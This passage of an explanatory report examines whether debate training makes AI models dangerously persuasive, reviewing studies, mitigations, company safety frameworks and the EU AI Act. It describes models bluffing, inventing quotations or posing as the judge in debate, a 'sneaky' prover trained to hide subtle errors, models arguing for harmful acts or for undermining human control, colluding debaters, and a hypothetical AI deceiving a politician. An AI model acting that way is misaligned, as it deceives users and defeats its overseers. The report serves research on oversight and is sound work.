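Models can also be trained directly to persuade. In the large British experiments of 2025, however, choosing replies by their predicted effect on people made leading commercial models only slightly more persuasive. If feedback from the target audience adds so little, feedback from a debate judge probably won't add much more. This is only a rough guide, because choosing among replies doesn't teach a model anything new, and longer reinforcement learning might do more.

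Someone who wants to build a manipulative model therefore has little need for debate training. They can take a capable model and reward it directly for changing people's minds, without an opponent that makes this harder. Accidental harm is a more serious concern. If debate training gave a company's main chatbot even a slight tendency to bluff, it could affect hundreds of millions of users.

### The missing experiment

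Arnesen and colleagues came closest to testing the link, since they trained a debater and a consultant from the same model. But their main experiments tested the debater only against opponents, and all the judges were models. A direct test would go as follows:

1. Make three copies of one base model. Train one by debate and one by consultancy, with the same judge, questions and amount of training, and leave the third alone.
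2. Randomly assign people to talk privately to one of the copies, which argues for either a true claim or a false one.
3. Measure people's beliefs before and after the conversation, and again a month later.
4. Check the transcripts for false statements and for important facts that the model left out.

The untrained copy shows how persuasive the model was to begin with. The main question is how the debate-trained copy differs from it:

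| Change after debate training | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More persuasive for true claims only | The model learned to use evidence, which helps less with false claims |
| More persuasive for true and false claims | The model became a better persuader in general, as the dual-use argument predicts |
| More persuasive for false claims only | The model learned tricks that work when nobody replies |
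| No more persuasive for either | The skill does not carry over to private conversations |

Comparing the consultancy-trained copy with the debate-trained copy would show whether having an opponent in training makes a difference. If only the consultancy-trained copy became much better at promoting false claims, debate would be the safer way to train a model on a judge's approval.

Some details of the experiment could change the answer. Debaters trained on QuALITY stories mostly learn to quote a text, but users wouldn't be discussing one, so the training should use factual questions. Researchers should test the model with both Alice's and Bob's debating instructions, because it may have learned different habits in each role. They could also tell the model in some conversations that a critic will check its claims. If it were more truthful only in those conversations, the model would have learned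 from debate to be honest when it expected a challenge.

This experiment would be large but feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues collected about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders and could estimate AI's lead to within about 1.5 points. Testing three copies of the model on two kinds of claim would take about 6,000 conversations for similar precision, roughly a third of the number in their study. Comparing how much each kind of training changes the gap between true and false claims would take more conversations. The researchers would also have to correct participants' false beliefs afterwards, as Costello and colleagues did.

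## Can training and deployment keep the useful skill and limit the harmful one?

Developers can take precautions without waiting for that experiment. They can control which outputs reach people, which behavior training rewards, what the model may say and which requests it accepts, and they can also help the listener. Most of these precautions risk blocking some persuasion that a judge or user would want.

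### Deploying only the first answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, proposes using debate only in training and showing users only Alice's first answer. This keeps Bob's bluffing away from users, but the skill stays in the weights that the two roles share. An operator who told the deployed model to attack a rival's product might bring back Bob's habits. Persuasion also shapes Alice's first answer, since her reward depended on convincing the judge.

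A developer could give the two roles separate weights and never release Bob's. The researchers note that this would double the memory needed. It might also improve training, because roles that share weights can interfere with each other's learning. They did not test separate weights, but they did try using an existing model as the critic without further training. In those preliminary runs, Alice did no better than she did without a critic, and sometimes worse. So a developer would probably still have to train a skilled attacker and then keep it secure.

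Keeping Bob available could also be useful after deployment. The researchers' summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests occasionally running a full debate at that stage to catch bad behaviour. It warns that this works only if both models are trying to win, since models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

### Rewarding accuracy instead of agreement

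Another approach is to change what the model learns to do. Suppose a model discusses two claims about the drug with a judge who knows little medicine. The true claim is that the drug relieves pain in more patients than a placebo, and the false one is that it has no serious side effects. If the model gives a sales pitch, the judge ends up 90% confident in both claims. If it explains the trial results instead, the judge ends up 80% confident in the true claim and 30% confident in the false one.

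| | Sales pitch | Setting out the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence in the true claim | 90% | 80% |
| Judge's confidence in the false claim | 90% | 30% |
| Average reward for agreement | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Average reward for accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A model rewarded for agreement is scored on the judge's confidence in whatever it argued. A model rewarded for accuracy is scored on the judge's confidence in the correct verdict, so it earns 0.70 if it leaves the judge 30% confident in a false claim. Rewarding accuracy therefore encourages the model to describe the trial rather than make the sales pitch that rewarding agreement would encourage.

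However, the model could score even higher on accuracy, at 0.80, by using the pitch for the true claim and the trial results for the false one. Rewarding accuracy therefore still allows manipulation, as long as it leads people to the right answer. Someone who judges persuasion by its process rather than its outcome would still object.

The developer also needs to know the right answers, and could then train the model on them directly. Rewarding the model for the judge's accuracy makes sense mainly if learning to explain known answers well also teaches it to explain unknown ones well. The earlier comparison on QuALITY stories is discouraging, because selecting for persuasion usually generalised better. The reward may also be hard to learn from. The Google DeepMind researchers suspect that Bob was slow to get better at convincing the judge of the truth because the judge's verdicts were too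 hard to change or too noisy.

### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

Training on correct answers alone can make a model harder to supervise. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model this way on primary-school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

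The researchers' alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using a mixture of right and wrong ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince it.
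3. A new round begins, and a fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest attempts to fool its predecessor.

The reward that worked best is based on how far the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the batch average. If a solution scores 0.5 above average, the helpful prover gains 0.5 if the solution is correct and loses 0.5 if it is not. The signs are reversed for the sneaky prover. Any solution that doesn't score above average earns −1, so a correct solution gets no credit if it doesn't convince the verifier.

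Over successive rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Contractors also got better and faster at checking its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though not as often as those of the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Training against a small model made solutions clearer to people, which is encouraging because running a small model costs a developer far less than hiring human judges.

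The sneaky role is more worrying. Its early solutions contained obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound with a single subtle flaw, and contractors caught fewer of these flaws. That comparison comes from a pilot study with design problems. But the sneaky and helpful provers were the same model with different instructions, so a company that released the helpful one would also be releasing a model trained to hide errors. Separate weights would help here too. The researchers did train some sneaky provers separately, but only to test the verifiers.

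The method also needs known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one fairly easy set of problems. Training was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust. Mathematics is also a favourable case because a reader can find a wrong step in a written solution, whereas a reader cannot spot a liver figure that the model has left out.

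### Training a judge when to change its mind

Developers can also train the model that listens. A judge is of little use if it gives in to whoever spoke last or never changes its mind. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue about trivia questions. They generated several replies at each turn, so each conversation branched into a tree. A reply scored one point if it gave the right answer, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. A reply that stuck to the right answer and led to two more right answers therefore scored three, while one that gave in to a wrong answer and led only to wrong answers scored zero.

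Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring reply. The researchers balanced the examples between resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones, and also trained versions on only one kind. The table shows how often the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, ended up with the right answer.

| Training | Started with the right answer, heard a wrong one | Started with a wrong answer, heard the right one | Overall |
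|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The version trained only to resist persuasion could hardly be corrected, and in some runs it refused to answer questions. But it did better than the balanced version on a separate test of resistance to misinformation, so a developer who tested only for resistance would have chosen the worst model in the table.

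Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what led a smaller model with balanced training to switch answers. The choice depended on the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and the alternative, while how confident the other model sounded had no significant effect. A judge trained this way might be less swayed by Bob's talk of catastrophic flaws. But it would need a reasonable idea of which answer is more plausible, and in scalable oversight the judge may have no idea, or be confidently wrong.

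The method has so far worked on questions with short, known answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that it could make models more stubborn and so harder to control. This would be a problem if a model began to treat its developers' corrections as bad arguments.

### Limiting what the model may say

Some restrictions need no training. An instruction to be accurate greatly weakened GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories, and limits on length and speed removed AI's advantage over coached debaters. Developers can apply either restriction to an existing model, and so can the operator who sets up a chatbot, but an operator who wants to deceive people won't ask for accuracy.

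A quotation-checking tool can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that they represent it fairly. For example, the quotation "The drug eased pain for six in ten patients" would pass even if it left out important caveats in the source.

The Google DeepMind team tried limiting Bob's speeches to 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy held up. Even 150 words leaves little room to explain a subtle error, so the researchers hope stronger judges or better rules will allow longer speeches.

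In a private chat, a length limit also lets the model choose what to cut. If it has an incentive to sell the drug, it may cut the liver figure first.

Some restrictions don't make persuasion harder to exploit. The Google DeepMind team also tried making Alice write in short numbered steps, without a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower than it did without this rule, then fell quickly. She also exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of seeing only one.

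### Teaching models to refuse

A model can also decline to persuade people of something harmful. To find out whether models do, the research organisation FAR.AI and its collaborators built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). The test, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Researchers can't ethically test whether a model could recruit volunteers to a terrorist group, and even a low success rate would matter if the model talked to enough people.

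APE has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers seriously harmful. The model under test is instructed to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. Another copy of GPT-4o classifies each of the model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identifies refusals.

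All the models argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for conspiracy theories and for undermining human control. They differed most on the seriously harmful acts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always refused, while Claude Opus 4 tried to persuade in about 30% of cases.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of the 100 seriously harmful cases. When Kowal and colleagues had the user ask for help with the same acts instead, GPT-4o refused every time. Both versions of the instructions described the exercise as a research study, so that framing doesn't explain the difference. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests for help with a crime but not requests to persuade someone to commit one.

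Developers can make models less willing to attempt harmful persuasion once they know about the problem. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that after the team contacted Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts than earlier versions. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 almost never argued for such acts. But a model that refuses the worst requests may still accept milder ones. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and Grok models still promoted conspiracy theories in most conversations when told to. Determined users can also remove such safeguards.

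APE's automated evaluator is reasonably reliable, agreeing with the majority verdict of three researchers 84% of the time. But when it had to rate the strength of an attempt on a 100-level scale, it was right only about 2% of the time, so the test counts weak and strong attempts equally.

APE covers only explicit requests to persuade. Kowal and colleagues point out that a misaligned model might instead spend a long time building a user's trust. Refusal training would not obviously help the patient with back pain either, since a model shouldn't always refuse to promote a legal drug. It could also interfere with debates that assign sides, since a model that refused to argue for falsehoods could not take part. Letting debaters choose their own answers would avoid some of this conflict.

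### Warning the listener

A short warning can make people noticeably harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model that was trying to change their views. Some first read a warning that language models may have motives other than accuracy, can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

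The notice reduced opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference. The notice didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which suggests they weren't simply dismissing everything a chatbot might tell them.

However, Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on persuasion that benefits people. The warning would be much less attractive if it also halved the effect of conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories. It could similarly weaken an honest debater's attempt to correct a judge's false belief.

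Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried a more specific warning, which appeared during the conversation. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on everyday topics, such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering the person towards risky financial decisions. For about half the participants, an interface called DISARM added three things:

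- After the chatbot's third reply, a notice said that it could be manipulative.
- A tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used: emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on it highlighted the words in question and explained the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.
- A summary kept count of the tactics used so far.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. People who had DISARM also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, though their willingness to act on its advice fell less.

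Few of them confronted the chatbot. About 40% of their messages contained no pushback, and fewer than 5% questioned its motives. People who pushed back more tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like this could make people feel safe enough to continue a conversation they would be better off leaving. They also cite research showing that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly.

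The biggest problem is that DISARM's labels came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and hidden incentive it would use, so the interface did not have to detect either. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators (kappa of 0.11 at most). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). The result therefore shows how well labels can protect people when the chatbot itself supplies them.

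Also, no one in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more suspicious. Much of the effect may have come from the opening notice. Smith and colleagues tested the whole interface together, and Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that a few sentences can have a substantial effect.

A better detector would need good examples of manipulation to learn from. Researchers could train a model to produce them, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using their sneaky prover this way to train critics. This approach is also dual-use, because to train a detector on the tactics that work on people, researchers would have to build a model that uses them well, and a list of the most effective ones would be useful to a fraudster.

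### Giving the listener a second model

A second model could argue the other side instead of labelling tactics. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), an essay about AI in government, recommends deploying AIs with conflicting goals so they can catch each other's lies. In its hypothetical example, a busy politician's AI falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is undermining her. A think-tank report and her chief of staff seem to confirm it, but both got their information from the same AI. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments available.

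The essay also gives several reasons why a rival model might not help:

- The two models might collude even if their goals differ.
- The rival might never see the lie, because nobody has given it access to the conversation or the evidence.
- The politician might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary AI mistake, or side with whichever model has served her best.
- If the first AI summarises her messages, it could misrepresent the correction before she reads it.

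Costello's corrective conversations and Carro's debates are somewhat encouraging, but in both cases the researchers made sure that people heard the other side. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug would hear it only if they thought to get a second opinion or had an assistant that offered one unprompted.

Who runs that assistant affects how well it could work. The company behind the chatbot can read the chatbot's instructions and perhaps its private reasoning, the kind of access that made DISARM's labels possible. But a company that profits from the persuasion has little reason to point it out. An independent operator would have a better incentive, but its assistant could see only the conversation, and Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from text alone and failed.

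## What do developers' rules and the law say about manipulation?

Developers decide for themselves whether to take most of these precautions. Their published policies differ on how dangerous persuasion is, and EU law bans only some manipulative uses of AI. None of the rules described below stops anyone from publishing a method for training a persuasive model.

### Is persuasion a severe risk?

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that name the capabilities they consider most dangerous and commit to safeguards if a model acquires them. In its original framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

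1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to put right.

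OpenAI decided that persuasion does not meet the conditions, citing its definition of severe harm. Persuasion arguably fails the fifth condition too, since the effect of a conversation mostly fades within months and Costello's corrective conversations reversed it within minutes. But a vote can't be undone if the effect fades after the election.

OpenAI also thinks that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and has supported state bills on labelling the origin of AI content. Such labels might expose a fake video, but they won't help someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot. In the meantime, OpenAI bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations. It still studies two related abilities: deceiving overseers to undermine safeguards, and tricking people as one step in a longer attack.

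The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had been one of the best parts of the original framework, because other companies had left it out. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Five months later, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach, announcing a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could cause severe harm by misusing it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. The company presented the threshold as a way to put its research on manipulation into practice.

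The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the threshold but still calls it exploratory. The company recommends protecting the weights of a model that reaches it, but not with measures that would greatly slow innovation, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind therefore treats slow harm as a reason for lighter security, while under OpenAI's conditions, slow and partly reversible harm is a reason to leave persuasion out altogether. Google DeepMind's response seems better while so little is known, because a company with a threshold has to keep measuring whether its models reach it.

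Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, meaning harm by people who use or steal the model. Its threshold therefore doesn't clearly cover a model that learns from people's approval to manipulate them, as in Williams's simulation. The April update added lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

The evidence behind the threshold comes from the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, in which 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. They gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read one-sided information cards, while others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in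 the other it was told not to deceive people or make things up.

Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion by making a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, or by giving up part of a bonus to donate it, invest it or try the supplement. The researchers later explained that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist. The table shows where the model's effect differed significantly from that of the cards.

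| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing opinion | More, in both versions | More, in both versions, especially with tactics | Less, without tactics |
| Switched sides | More, in both versions | More, in both versions | More, with tactics only |
| Made a commitment in principle | More, in both versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
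| Gave up money | No clear difference | More, in both versions | No clear difference |

On public policy, the model was about equally effective whether or not it was told to use manipulative tactics. An AI judge found cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict what a model will do in another.

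Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies this kind of test to a release decision. The model changed people's minds more than the non-AI baseline did, but not significantly more than earlier models did. It stayed below the alert threshold, the level that would prompt a closer look.

The experiments count any change in belief or behaviour, however the model achieved it. A model that convinced people with excellent evidence would also score highly, so this threshold for manipulation depends partly on a test of persuasion in general. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm in an experiment, so the company has to infer that risk from what people do with a small bonus. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that the team is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs and plans to study audio,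 video and images.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution to train its general-access Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot direct it to manipulate users against the users' own interests.

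This still allows Claude to argue an assigned side. The constitution's honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, even if it disagrees with the essay. The user knows they asked for a persuasive essay, and a judge in a debate likewise knows that the debaters may not believe what they argue.

But someone who agrees to hear insincere arguments has not also agreed to hear invented evidence. In some runs of Google DeepMind's experiments, models trained on a judge's verdicts learned to make up quotations or pose as the judge. A developer who wanted debaters to follow the constitution would have to penalise these tricks separately, because a reward for winning also reinforces them.

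If the user posts the essay as their own sincere opinion, Claude has been honest with the user, but readers don't know that a model wrote it to order. Under the constitution, whether Claude should help with such an essay depends mainly on the harm it might do, not on Claude's honesty.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a user who asks for a one-sided essay usually wants one. Honesty and human agency both weigh against covertly steering a user. These values are broad, so the model has to use its judgement in cases that fall between a requested one-sided essay and covert steering.

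The February 2025 version had a more specific rule for politics, which allowed the model to write persuasive material for a general audience but not material tailored to exploit a particular person or group. The rule prohibited some of the most worrying uses, but the research on personalisation suggests that political material keeps most of its persuasive effect without tailoring.

Both documents mainly describe the model that users interact with. They don't settle what a developer should do when it uses the same weights to play Bob in training and later to answer customers. Arguing an assigned side is compatible with both documents, but rewarding a model for bluffing could teach it habits that neither permits.

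### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban, in Article 5, applies only when three elements are present:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
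2. **Distorted behaviour.** The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. **Significant harm.** That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only when the harm is significant.

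The ban can apply whether distortion is the system's aim or only its effect, so a company can't avoid it just by showing that it didn't mean to distort anyone's decisions. The company might still argue that a technique the model learned from users' approval was not "purposefully" manipulative.

Akbulut and colleagues use a broader definition of harm in their experiments, partly because many small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. The ban may miss harms that add up this way. A chatbot that talks a million people into wasting €5 each does €5 million of damage, but a court might not consider any one of them significantly harmed.

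### The Code of Practice

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the Act. They can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which lists four risks they must assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation mainly as influence over large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people can't easily detect the influence. Under the Code, unlike Article 5, companies assess what a model could do, before anyone has used it to cause harm.

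Because of the Code, OpenAI again lists manipulation as a risk in one of its frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets European and Californian rules and includes harmful manipulation, with election interference and influence operations as examples. But OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, as the foundation of its approach. The new framework defines no risk tiers for manipulation, though it defines three for each of the other categories. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

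Monitoring can catch a group that uses ChatGPT to write hundreds of fake political posts. It is less useful for detecting private persuasion, because a transcript doesn't show what the user would have believed without the conversation. Google DeepMind's trials provide that comparison, but they can't show who will misuse a model once it is available. The two methods find different problems, so using one doesn't justify skipping the other.

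Other companies have adopted the category. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it as a dual-use capability, together with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

### Three cases

The table applies the three elements of the EU's main ban to an experiment, a product and a political campaign.

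| Case | Manipulative technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate experiment inside a laboratory | Possibly, if a debater invents evidence | Possibly, if the judge picks the wrong answer | No, if the question is about a story |
| A chatbot that secretly promotes a product | Probably, since it hides whose interests it serves | Yes, if the user would not otherwise have bought it | Depends on the product |
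| An openly labelled campaign bot | Only if it deceives or exploits people in other ways | Possibly | Hard to show |

The experiment is the easiest case because it causes no harm and because the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not rely on it if it posted a debate-trained model's comments on a public forum, as the Zurich researchers did with their model's comments. Once a company releases a debate-trained model, the ordinary rules apply.

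The company frameworks make a similar distinction. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders, but not during development. That is reasonable for manipulation of the public, but it leaves research ethics committees to protect the paid judges in an experiment.

The AI Act's ban might not cover the secret promoter if it only sells an unnecessary upgrade. Older EU rules on unfair commercial practices are stricter here, because they can treat hidden commercial intent as misleading if it is likely to affect a purchase, even without significant harm. The manufacturer in the earlier drug example would face a simpler obstacle, the EU's ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public. A liver injury could also count as significant harm under the AI Act. Neither example would come near the thresholds in the company frameworks, which concern harm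 on a far larger scale.

The campaign bot meets the Act's separate requirement that people know when they are talking to an AI. The ban on manipulation does not apply if the bot argues openly and honestly. Even if it misleads voters, it would be hard to show what significant harm followed from a particular vote. The Act also classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU has separate transparency rules for political advertising.

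OpenAI's own policy is stricter on the campaign bot than the law is, because it prohibits campaigning with OpenAI's products. The rule is simple to enforce, but it bans honest persuaders along with deceptive ones. Labelling the bot as AI has limits too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Tomaino's participants argued less when they knew they were talking to an AI. A label also doesn't show voters whether the bot's claims are true or what it has left out.

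### Who should have access to persuasive models?

Stricter control over persuasive AI could concentrate influence in a few hands. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If only some people can use the best models, large companies, wealthy campaigns and governments could replace their human persuaders with better ones. If everyone can use the models, the companies that build them would still have power because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

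Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same chatbot, which argues fluently for one side but adds so many caveats when arguing for the other that it persuades nobody. The contest would be unfair even though both sides had equal access. Refusal training raises the same problem. Few people would mind that GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories when told to promote them, but a company that trained its model to respond this way to requests to argue for one side of a disputed tax policy would be taking a political side.

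In *Import AI 462*, Clark describes a choice between letting markets or governments control persuasive AI. If the market decides who gets it, advertising and marketing could become far more effective, with side effects for everyone else. If only governments have it, an authoritarian regime could use it to stay in power. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells some of the most persuasive models in Hackenburg's experiments, but that doesn't make the concern about governments less valid.

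Wide access also has benefits. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals, and might leave citizens better informed if the models are accurate. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Wide access would also let people run an independent assistant that argues back, instead of relying on the company that is trying to persuade them.

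The case against open release is that it gives fraudsters and propagandists the same tools. It also disables most of the precautions discussed earlier. A company that runs its own model can monitor conversations, cap the length of replies and cut off a customer who misuses it. Once anyone can download the weights, the company can do none of this, and users can train away the model's refusals.

Persuasive ability is also hard to restrict on its own. The models that beat champion debaters were general-purpose assistants following ordinary instructions, so keeping them from the public would mean withholding models that people also use to write code or study for exams. Rules about use avoid this problem. For example, a law can require a seller to reveal who is paying for a chatbot's advice without regulating who may own a capable model.

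### Releasing weights and methods

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a rule about releasing the weights of persuasive models. It recommends security to prevent theft of the weights once a model reaches the manipulation threshold, because anyone who has them may be able to remove the safeguards. But the company can still release the weights openly if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

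It can also accept weaker protection if other companies' comparable models are already available with less protection. This makes sense for a single company, since its release would then add little risk, but it means one careless open release could lower the standard for everyone. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole field follows them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for persuasion that could trigger limits on a release. Even if it had one, a more persuasive version of an existing model might get little scrutiny. Debate training, like most training for persuasion, is a form of fine-tuning. Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one that fell below the danger threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety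 researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

The EU's ban on manipulation applies to open-source systems too, but it covers what a system does to people, not the publication of weights that someone could use to build a manipulative system. The Code of Practice requires developers to consider manipulation before they release a model, openly or otherwise, but it applies only to models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes such risks only above a very high level of training compute. ToMAP's three-billion-parameter persuader, which beat GPT-4o on average at persuading other models, falls far below that level.

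None of these rules covers publishing methods for making AI more persuasive. DeepDebater's code is public, and anyone can read how Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to choose the most persuasive reply. Restricting such publications would hurt oversight, because people looking for weaknesses in debate need to know how it works. A narrower restriction could cover the parts that mainly help a manipulator, such as a scoring model trained on which replies changed real people's minds. Researchers could keep that model private and still publish the experiment and its results.
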